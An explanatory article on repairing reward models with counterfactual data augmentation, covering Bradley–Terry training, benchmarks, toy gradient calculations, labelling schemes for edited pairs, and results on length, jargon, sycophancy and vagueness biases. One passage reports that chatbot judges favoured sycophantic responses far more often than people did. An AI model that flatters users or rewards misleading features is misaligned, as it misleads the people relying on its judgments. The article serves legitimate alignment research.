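# Counterfactual data augmentation for reward models that miss flaws in responses

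## What does it mean for a reward model to be insensitive to a flaw?

Counterfactual data augmentation is a method for repairing reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and other large language models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should rise with the quality of the response. The number can go wrong by hardly falling when a response gets worse, or by rising with something irrelevant to quality, such as length. To repair the model, a person or, more often, a second language model rewrites a response so that it differs from the original in one chosen respect, and both versions go into the training data with a label. This can teach a reward model about the kinds of error the edits cover, but it is much less clear whether it teaches anything about other kinds.

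### How preference pairs train a reward model

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write down what makes a response good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still confidently pick the more accurate of two answers. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, in which a person or a model has labeled the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then copy an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure in detail.

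The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on ranking things by comparing them two at a time. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss on a pair with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

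$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The gradient from each pair is proportional to one minus the probability, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes the parameters little.

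The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Whatever the two responses have in common therefore cancels out, and the pair provides no information about how much those shared features are worth.

Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of a human rater. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). People read only a small share of the text in any of these processes, so scoring errors tend to go uncorrected.

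Some systems instead use a pairwise preference model, which reads two responses together and outputs the probability that one is better, without scoring either separately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a model can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which single scores cannot. However, its output may change with the order of the two responses, and fully ranking K responses takes on the order of K² comparisons, whereas a scoring model needs only K evaluations. Developers may use both kinds of model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, reports using single scores to guide training and both kinds of model to measure win rates. The definitions below also apply to pairwise models, with the log-odds of the preference replacing the score difference.

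### Insensitivity and over-sensitivity

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) divides the properties of a response into two groups. Causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine how well the response answers the prompt. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, correlate with the preference labels in the data but don't make a response better. The paper models the true reward as a function of only the prompt and the causal attributes. It assumes that there are few causal attributes and many spurious ones, most of them unknown.

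Whether a property is causal or spurious can depend on the prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of conciseness, which should be higher in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. Similarly, length is spurious for most questions but causal when the user has asked for one sentence.

A flaw is a defect along a causal attribute. A reward model is *insensitive* to a flaw if its score barely changes when the flaw appears and all else stays the same. For example, a model is insensitive to a dosage error if its score barely drops when an answer about a medicine gives the dose as 500 milligrams instead of the correct 50. A model is *over-sensitive* if its score changes when only a spurious attribute changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a sentence listing three benefits of exercise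 as a numbered list of the same three benefits. A large jump in the score for the list would be over-sensitivity.

Training a reward model to ignore irrelevant changes does not necessarily teach it to notice flaws. A model that gave every response the same score would be unaffected by formatting, but it would also miss every flaw. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in two models that score step-by-step reasoning. Rewording hardly changed their scores, but many solutions kept high scores after their logic was corrupted.

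To tell which error a model is making, we need responses that differ in one respect at a time. A counterfactual pair is a response and an edited version of it, where the edit should change one attribute and leave the rest alone. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that shows both errors at once. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, and the scores come from a public reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

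| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat illustrates quantum superposition, with a one-sentence explanation | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The first two answers form a counterfactual pair for accuracy. Changing one word makes the answer wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 50.2% preference for the correct answer, barely above chance, so the model is insensitive to this mistake. The second and third answers form a pair for length. Both make the same mistake, and the padding raises the score by 0.19, nineteen times as much as the mistake lowered it. (The extra clause arguably adds a little content too, since real edits seldom change only one thing.) Comparing only the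 first and third answers would show that the model scores a wrong answer above a right one, but not how much of that is due to its insensitivity to the mistake and how much to its bias toward length.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss this insensitivity. In the example, the test counts the first pair as correct because 4.48 is larger than 4.47. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem in reward model evaluation, since a model can rank a pair correctly with dangerously low confidence and accuracy won't show it. The paper measures how far the preference probability falls under a disturbance, whether or not the ranking flips.

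### Why ordinary preference data leaves both errors in place

One might hope that enough preference pairs would sort this out. A toy calculation shows why they may not. Let a response have two attributes, accuracy a and length b, and let the reward model's score be w₁a + w₂b. For a given pair, write Δa and Δb for the differences between the two responses. The score difference is

$$w_1\,\Delta a + w_2\,\Delta b.$$

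Now suppose the more accurate response in every pair is also longer by the same amount, so that Δa = Δb. The difference becomes (w₁ + w₂)Δa, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. A model that puts all its weight on length fits the data as well as one that puts all its weight on accuracy, even though it is insensitive to accuracy and over-sensitive to length.

Attributes in natural data are less strongly linked than that, but they are still correlated. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following. To test the effect of such a correlation, they generated labels from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained Bradley–Terry models on sets of pairs with different degrees of correlation between the two attributes. They then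 tested each model on new responses with the same correlation as its training set and on responses with a negative correlation.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation does not explain all of the loss, because some appears even with no correlation in training. But the gap widens steadily as the correlation strengthens, from about five points to about ten. The first column of accuracies hardly changes, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would barely reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had already described how a learned reward can reach near-perfect test accuracy by relying on nuisance variables. In the UltraFeedback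 experiment, however, both attributes are causal. A reward model can therefore mistake one good quality for another, and removing differences in length and formatting would not help.

The preference for a spurious attribute in training data can be quite mild. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data of several popular open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Each of those choices may have been right on its merits, but a model that learns "lists are better" still lowers its loss.

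A second gap in the toy formula is that w₁ drops out of the loss if Δa is zero in every pair. This happens with any flaw that both responses nearly always have or both nearly always lack. If no response in a dataset invents a citation, training doesn't teach the model to penalize invented citations, and its reaction to one depends on what it inherited from the underlying language model. Such gaps are probably common, since nobody picks natural pairs to cover a list of flaws. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), which describes how to build preference data around explicit criteria, warns that a randomly drawn pair may differ mostly in fluency or formatting and hardly at all in the criterion of interest.

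Even when a flaw separates the two responses, the rater has to notice it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters with limited attention and shows that their comparisons conflate responses that are close in value with responses whose difference is hard to spot. If raters overlook a subtle error, their labels split about evenly, and the Bradley–Terry loss drives the score difference towards zero, which teaches the model to be insensitive to the error. Xing shows that collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this distortion.

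### Which of the two errors researchers try to fix

Most published fixes target over-sensitivity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that work on robust reward models mainly deals with artefacts such as length and formatting, and Srivastava and colleagues add that many methods handle only spurious factors named in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, add training pairs that penalise five listed features. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares surface-only edits of the chosen responses before training. It then measures during training how much each pair's score difference changes between the original and edited versions, and gives less weight to the pairs with the largest changes.

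Fewer methods directly train reward models to be sensitive to flaws than to ignore harmless edits. Srivastava and colleagues do train sensitivity, using pairs in which a language model has made a response worse or better along one causal attribute. Such methods are probably rarer partly because the pairs are harder to make. A harmless edit should always leave the score unchanged, whereas a sensitivity pair requires someone to name a flaw, write a convincing instance of it and check that the response got worse.

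The two kinds of repair, removing a bias and restoring sensitivity to a flaw, sometimes overlap. Bharadwaj and colleagues count vagueness among their five biases, but vagueness makes an answer to a scientific question worse. A reward model that prefers vague answers is therefore rewarding a causal attribute in the wrong direction, and training against that preference also repairs the model's sensitivity.

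### Four benchmarks

**RewardBench**, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. The reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The Reasoning section includes pairs of correct and buggy code, which come close to counterfactual pairs. But many Chat pairs match a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so the two responses differ in many attributes at once.

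**RewardBench 2**, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people, in six domains that include factuality and precise instruction-following. The reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The Ties domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises strong preferences among them.

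**RM-Bench**, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the two errors separately. In most of its domains, one language model writes both the right and the wrong response, and the wrong one often contains only a subtle error. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. "Normal" accuracy is measured on pairs in the same style, and "hard" accuracy on pairs where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on the hard pairs, which is below chance.

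**reWordBench**, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), alters RewardBench items in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, that should preserve the meaning or at least the ranking. It measures the resulting drop in accuracy. Swapping the formats of the two mathematical answers lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. A small drop is good evidence against over-sensitivity, but it isn't evidence about how the model handles flaws that the original pairs don't contain.

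## How do counterfactual pairs change what a reward model learns?

Counterfactual data augmentation came to reward models from text classification, where a model reads a single text and assigns it a label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to edit film reviews already labelled positive or negative. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label fitted, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding needless changes. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene from a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

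The word "horror" shows why the edits are so sparing. It appeared mostly in negative reviews, so a classifier trained on the original reviews learns that it predicts a negative label. But a worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to delete the word. It then appears once with each label and stops predicting either, even if nobody knew beforehand that it was a problem. The words that the worker did change still predict the label.

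Kaushik and colleagues tested this with several classifiers. The results below are for a support vector machine, which here gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% |

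With two equally common labels, 51% is no better than guessing, so the classifier must have relied heavily on words the workers left alone. Doubling the number of original reviews hardly helped, but adding the edited ones did, and accuracy on original reviews was only 1.4 points lower than with the same amount of unedited data. BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text, had less room to improve. Trained on 1,700 original reviews, it scored 82.2% on the edited ones, and adding the edits raised this to 95.1%.

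The edited test reviews came from the same workers and instructions as the edited training reviews, so the table provides little evidence about other kinds of change. On a different task, natural language inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that augmented data led to no better generalization than unaugmented data (*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*). Editing can also leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from original ones, and it succeeded 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This could be a problem for a reward model, because if the worse response in every added pair is a rewrite, the marks of rewriting are themselves a spurious attribute.

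### A worked example with three attributes

A reward model learns from differences between responses, so the effect of an edit works out somewhat differently than in a classifier. Take the toy reward from the previous section and add a third attribute, c, which is 1 if all citations in a response are genuine and 0 if one is invented:

$$r = w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 c.$$

As before, a is accuracy and b is length. Write d = (Δa, Δb, Δc) for the differences between the preferred response and the other one, and G for the score gap, which is w₁Δa + w₂Δb + w₃Δc. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the weights is

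$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(G)\big)\, d,$$

so each training step adds a positive multiple of d to the weights.

Suppose the true weight on accuracy is 2 and the true weight on length is 0. In every natural pair, the more accurate response is also longer, and neither response invents a citation, so d = (1, 1, 0). Raters pick the more accurate response 88% of the time, because σ(2) = 0.88. As the previous section showed, such pairs determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 2 here. A model that starts with both weights at zero ends up at (1, 1), even with many more pairs of the same kind, because every training step raises both weights equally.

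If we add rater-labeled counterfactual pairs that differ only in accuracy, with d = (1, 0, 0), the model has to predict 88% on these too. That requires w₁ = 2, and the natural pairs then force w₂ to 0. Neutral pairs that differ only in length, with d = (0, 1, 0), give the same weights. A tie means that both responses should get the same score, so w₂ = 0, and the natural pairs then force w₁ to 2. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build real pairs like these to separate the quality of a response's content from its verbosity.

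Either kind of pair is enough in this small example, but accuracy pairs alone are not enough when there are more spurious attributes. If formatting also rises with accuracy and length in every natural pair, setting w₁ to 2 only forces the weights on length and formatting to add up to zero. The model could still reward lists and penalize long answers by the same amount.

The weight on genuine citations, w₃, keeps its starting value because Δc is zero in every pair, natural or edited, so the third component of every gradient is also zero. The previous section described this gap in natural data, and adding more accuracy edits does not close it.

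Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove more general versions of these results in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss, and its score is an *implicit reward*, which measures how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the original model did. For a linear score and small gaps, they show that a spurious attribute can gain weight either because preferred responses have more of it on average or because its differences are correlated with differences in a causal attribute. Both patterns come from the data source, so more data from that source removes neither. Neutral pairs help because each response wins half the time, so on average they don't pull the model toward the spurious attribute, and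 any weight on it raises the loss on these pairs.

### How editing one causal attribute can damage another

The weight on citations did not change because citations never varied. When a causal attribute varies in natural data but is not edited, augmentation can make the model worse at judging that attribute.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows this for a linear classifier. Suppose that several features of a text affect its label, and that editors flip the label by changing only one. The others then appear unchanged under both labels, just as "horror" did, and the classifier learns to ignore them. If the editors change every causal feature, the classifier recovers the right weights. If the features they change carry less than about 77% of the causal signal (measured by squared feature means), it does worse than it would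 with no edits. That figure depends on the paper's modeling assumptions, including normally distributed features of equal variance, but it suggests that using only a few kinds of edit may be worse than using none.

Preference pairs avoid the direct form of this problem because an unedited attribute has the same value in both responses. It cancels, so the edited pair does not push the attribute's weight toward zero. The problem can still arise indirectly, as another small calculation shows.

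This example ignores length and assumes that accuracy and genuine citations each have a true weight of 1 and always rise together in natural pairs. Raters choose the better response 88% of the time, so the model fits the natural pairs when its weights for accuracy (w₁) and genuine citations (w₃) add up to 2. If the training data also included pairs that differ only in accuracy, and their labels reflected how often raters would choose the accurate response (73% for a weight of 1), the model would learn the correct weights, (1, 1). But the person or program that makes an edited pair usually labels the corrupted response as worse every time. The loss on such pairs keeps falling as w₁ grows, and w₃ must then fall by the same amount for the model to keep fitting the natural pairs. When w₁ reaches 3, w₃ is −1 and the model scores invented citations above genuine ones.

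This is an extreme case, since in real data the two attributes would not always change together, and developers stop training long before the weights approach infinity. Still, the labels on edited pairs can do harm even when they are all correct, because a label that is always the same shows which response is better but not by how much.

### From weights to a network

A real reward model has billions of parameters, with no separate weight for an attribute such as citations. Nearly all of the parameters affect many attributes at once, so training on one flaw might change how the model scores another. A short derivation gives the size of that change.

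Let θ stand for all the parameters. Let p be a training pair and q a new pair, and write G_p and G_q for their score gaps, each counted as the better response's score minus the worse one's. The gradient of the loss on p is −(1 − σ(G_p))∇G_p, so a training step with learning rate η changes the parameters to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(G_p)\big)\,\nabla G_p .$$

For a small step, the gap on the new pair changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this change in the parameters:

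$$\Delta G_q \approx \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(G_p)\big)\,\langle \nabla G_q, \nabla G_p\rangle .$$

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the change in a single response's score. Subtracting the formulas for two responses gives the one above. The learning rate and the factor 1 − σ(G_p) are always positive, so the change in the gap on q has the same sign as the inner product. If the inner product is positive, training on p widens the gap on q, and the model becomes more sensitive to a flaw that was in none of its training edits. If it is zero, the gap doesn't change to first order, and if it is negative, the gap narrows.

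The linear example is a special case in which the gradient of a gap is the difference vector d. The accuracy edit has d = (1, 0, 0) and a pair that differs only in citations has d = (0, 0, 1), so their inner product is zero.

Razin and colleagues also analyze the case where training changes only the last layer. The rest of the network turns each response into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The gradient of the gap between two responses' scores is then the difference between their representations. Whether a repair carries over to a held-out flaw therefore depends on whether the two flaws change the representation in similar directions. The language model that the developer started with determines those directions.

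Suppose a representation has separate directions for truth, specific detail and politeness, and the held-out flaw is an invented citation. Removing the citation makes the answer truer but less specific, so the honest answer minus the flawed one is (1, −1, 0). The table shows how three training edits would affect this gap.

| Training edit | Better minus worse | Inner product | Gap between honest and invented |
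|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose against wrong dose | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Widens |
| Polite answer against rude answer | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | Stays the same |
| Specific answer against vague answer | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | Narrows |

The numbers are made up, but the last row shows a plausible side effect: teaching a reward model to dislike vagueness may also teach it to like fabricated detail. A developer can't see these directions just by looking at a real model, but can compute their inner product given examples of both flaws.

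Razin and colleagues found that the same training pairs can help one type of reward model rank new wordings and harm another. In a deliberately simple experiment, they gave models prompts asking whether they agreed with a statement, trained them to prefer four fixed responses expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, and tested them on paraphrases of those responses. Ordinary reward models, which have a last layer that outputs a score, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit rewards, which are computed from a language model's probabilities, ranked only about 2% of them correctly, despite perfect accuracy on the original wordings. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the implicit reward of others. The researchers also proved that, with one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words that never occurred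 in training.

The success of the ordinary reward models is encouraging, but a paraphrase is about the easiest test of transfer, because the attribute was the same in training and testing and only the words changed. Transferring from wrong doses to invented citations is harder, and transferring from wrong doses to a missing safety warning is harder still.

The formula describes only one small step, and the gradients themselves change over thousands of steps. Razin and colleagues assume fixed representations in their theory, but they still found the predicted pattern in experiments that trained all the parameters. The formula also omits the effect of the rest of the training data. In the example where w₃ fell to −1, the accuracy edits and the citation pair had an inner product of zero. The harm came from training on the natural pairs, which lowered w₃ to offset the rise in w₁. A developer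 therefore can't conclude from a zero inner product that the edits won't affect how the model scores a held-out flaw.

### Three ways to label an edited pair

So far we have assumed that an edited pair comes with a suitable label. Researchers have used three kinds of label, and the reward model learns something different from each.

Each pair consists of a response and an edited version of it, where the edit either adds a flaw or removes one. The version without the flaw is the chosen response in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

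Srivastava and colleagues use this label for their edits along causal attributes. It is the only one of the three that directly teaches sensitivity to a flaw, because the two responses differ in little else. It does not convey how serious the flaw is, so a misplaced comma and a tenfold overdose get the same label (see the section on damage to other attributes). It also doesn't directly reduce over-sensitivity. An accuracy pair raises the weight on accuracy but leaves the weight on length unchanged unless natural pairs lower it. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, adds a loss for neutral pairs to the ordinary loss, and this limitation may partly explain why they got better results with neutral pairs than without them.

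**Tie.** If an edit changes only a spurious attribute, neither response is better. Writing G for the gap between them, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(G) + \log \sigma(-G)\big],$$

which averages the ordinary loss over the two possible winners. It is smallest when G = 0, where it equals 0.69. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give its gradient, which for a linear reward is

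$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{G}{2}\big)\, d .$$

If the two responses match on every causal attribute, the components of d for those attributes are zero, so the pair cannot directly change their weights. The gradient for a neutral pair is also zero when the model already scores both responses equally, so the pair changes no weights.

Moya and colleagues used this last fact when training a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test. Adding 500 neutral pairs chosen at random gave 74.6% accuracy on the test, and adding the 500 on which the model's implicit rewards differed most gave 92.1%.

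A neutral pair can also make a reward model rely more on a spurious attribute. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on length and −0.5 on lists, and one response in a neutral pair is both longer and formatted as a list. That response scores 0.5 higher, so training lowers both weights. The model then rewards length less but penalises lists more. In simulations with a linear reward, Moya and colleagues predicted whether a neutral pair would lower or raise overall reliance on spurious attributes, and they were right 99.8% of the time. Making this prediction requires knowing which attributes are spurious, and developers often don't.

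A worse problem can arise when a model has been using a spurious attribute to detect a real flaw. Suppose one answer about a medicine includes a warning about side effects, and a copy omits it. The complete answer is better and also longer, so a model that prefers long answers will rank the two correctly for the wrong reason. Training on neutral pairs that differ in length will remove this preference, and the model will then miss the omission unless other pairs teach it to value the warning.

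All of this assumes that the label is right. If a "harmless" rewrite has dropped a fact without anyone noticing, the tie label teaches the model that the fact doesn't matter. One participant in the discussion under the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* considers what happens if judges can recognise only responses that look equally good on careful inspection. Neutral pairs can then make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but they can't stop it from learning to reward things that mislead even a careful judge.

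Bharadwaj and colleagues start from natural pairs in which neither response shows a given bias. They have a language model add the bias to the rejected response, then train the reward model, again with the ordinary loss, to prefer the original chosen response to the biased rewrite.

The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs already differed before the edit, so the pairs are not strictly counterfactual. The label is still fairly reliable, because the rejected response had already lost and padding or jargon is unlikely to have made it the better one. But the pairs don't isolate the effect of the edit. If the chosen response is more accurate and the rewrite is longer, then d = (1, −1, 0), and the model can reduce the loss by giving more weight to accuracy, less weight to length, or both.

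The table shows how one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the toy model's weights under each label, when the labelled winner always wins. The weights start at (1, 1, 0), the values that natural pairs produced.

| Training pair | d (accuracy, length, citations) | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pair | (1, 1, 0) | (+0.12, +0.12, 0) |
| Accuracy edit, better or worse | (1, 0, 0) | (+0.27, 0, 0) |
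| Length edit, tie | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −0.23, 0) |
| Original over padded rewrite | (1, −1, 0) | (+0.50, −0.50, 0) |

The padded rewrite produces the largest change because the current model gives both responses in that pair the same score, with the rewrite's extra length offsetting its inaccuracy. But the loss keeps decreasing as the weight on length falls below zero, so the model may end up penalising length itself. Including a pair labelled as a tie would stop the weight at zero.

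Bharadwaj and colleagues did find some overcorrection. They measured how often a model's choice between two versions of a response differed from the choice of most human raters. After training, this rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. They attribute the increase to biases that were not too strong before training, when the models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less. Training on ties would not have solved the problem with lists either, because people usually preferred the list in these comparisons and a model trained to score both versions equally would also have disagreed with them.

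## How is a reward model trained against flaws named in advance?

Before training a reward model against a feature, a developer needs to know whether the model rewards that feature more than people would. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this for five features common in text from language models. They call these features biases: length (extra words that add nothing), structure (lists where prose would do), jargon (technical terms the reader doesn't need), sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

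### How far reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 100 questions for each bias. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared to classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a specific answer is clearly more useful. For each question, the language model GPT-4o rewrote an answer to show more of the bias, then rewrote the result to show less of it, so both answers in the pair contain traces of rewriting.

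Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the biases, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. After the researchers dropped ties and split votes, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each bias.

They then computed two numbers. Let Δsᵢ be the score of the biased version minus the score of the other version in pair i, and let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the biased version and 0 otherwise. With 𝟙 standing for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't,

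$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the biased version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Suppose people prefer the biased version in three pairs out of ten and the model prefers it in six. The human skew is 30% and the model's is 60%. Miscalibration is 30% if the model's six pairs include the people's three, and 90% if none overlap. A model could also match the human skew by choosing the biased version in three pairs where people did not, and it would still disagree with people 60% of the time. A blanket penalty on a feature can therefore make the model's skew match the human skew without teaching the model when people prefer the feature.

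The researchers tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

On jargon, the models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time, and the two disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The gap of about 27 points can't by itself account for that much disagreement. In at least 12% of all pairs, the models must also have chosen the plain version when people preferred the technical one. That is more than half of the pairs where people preferred the technical version. So the models seem to have been bad at identifying when technical language helps, as well as choosing it too often.

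The researchers also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge pairs of responses directly. These chatbots preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether the reward models learned these preferences from their training data. They measured each bias, using the number of tokens for length, for example, or the presence of a list for structure. They then correlated the difference between two responses on that measure with which response was chosen. On the edited pairs, the average correlation across the five biases was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model favored the features fairly strongly while people mildly disliked them. In the natural training pairs, human choices correlated positively with both structure and jargon, and the researchers suggest that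 training amplifies such mild patterns.

That explanation fits the toy example in which length and accuracy always rise together, but the correlations don't establish it. A direct test would compare two reward models, one trained on data with the pattern and one on data without it. The jargon figures offer some support for the explanation. Raters in the natural data chose the response with jargon slightly more often than not, while people judging the edited pairs mostly rejected it. Natural jargon may often come with real expertise, which an edit that only adds technical terms doesn't supply. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more easily when little else differs between the responses.

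### Results for each bias

To repair finished reward models, the researchers trained them further, with a separate run for each bias. As in the previous section, they trained each model to prefer the chosen response in a Skywork pair to a biased rewrite of the rejected one, written by GPT-4o. They labeled length by comparing token counts and prompted a language model to label lists, jargon and vagueness. Each bias needed only 500 to 1,000 new pairs, whereas the Skywork collection has about 80,000. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, in which the bias was about as common as in the original training data, so that the new pairs would not distort what the models had learned about normal responses.

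The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Bias | New pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
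| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the whole improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three biases. Vagueness and jargon are the only two biases for which the interval for miscalibration excludes zero. Average scores on RewardBench, which the researchers call a coarse check on overall quality, hardly changed.

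For the length bias, the models chose the longer version much less often after training, but their choices matched people's only slightly more often. Training seems to have lowered their scores for long answers without teaching them which long answers people prefer. The averages across all five biases show the same pattern. The gap between model skew and human skew halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while miscalibration fell by about a sixth.

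The gains for vagueness and jargon are large enough to take seriously, but the test favored the trained models because GPT-4o wrote the biased responses for both training and testing, from the same instructions. The models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's particular way of being vague, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not cover the ways these biases appear in ordinary writing. The models could also have learned to score rewritten text lower in general, since only the rejected response was a rewrite in training, but that would not have helped much on the test, where both versions are rewrites.

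An additional run trained on 1,500 pooled pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. The results were close to those of the separate runs.

| Bias | Skew before | Skew after joint training | Human skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% | −3.6 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated | −17.9 |

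RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average. A developer can apparently repair three biases at once with fewer pairs for each. The improvement for length was as large as before with half as many length pairs. The jargon and vagueness pairs may have helped, or 500 length pairs may already have been enough, but the intervals are too wide to tell which.
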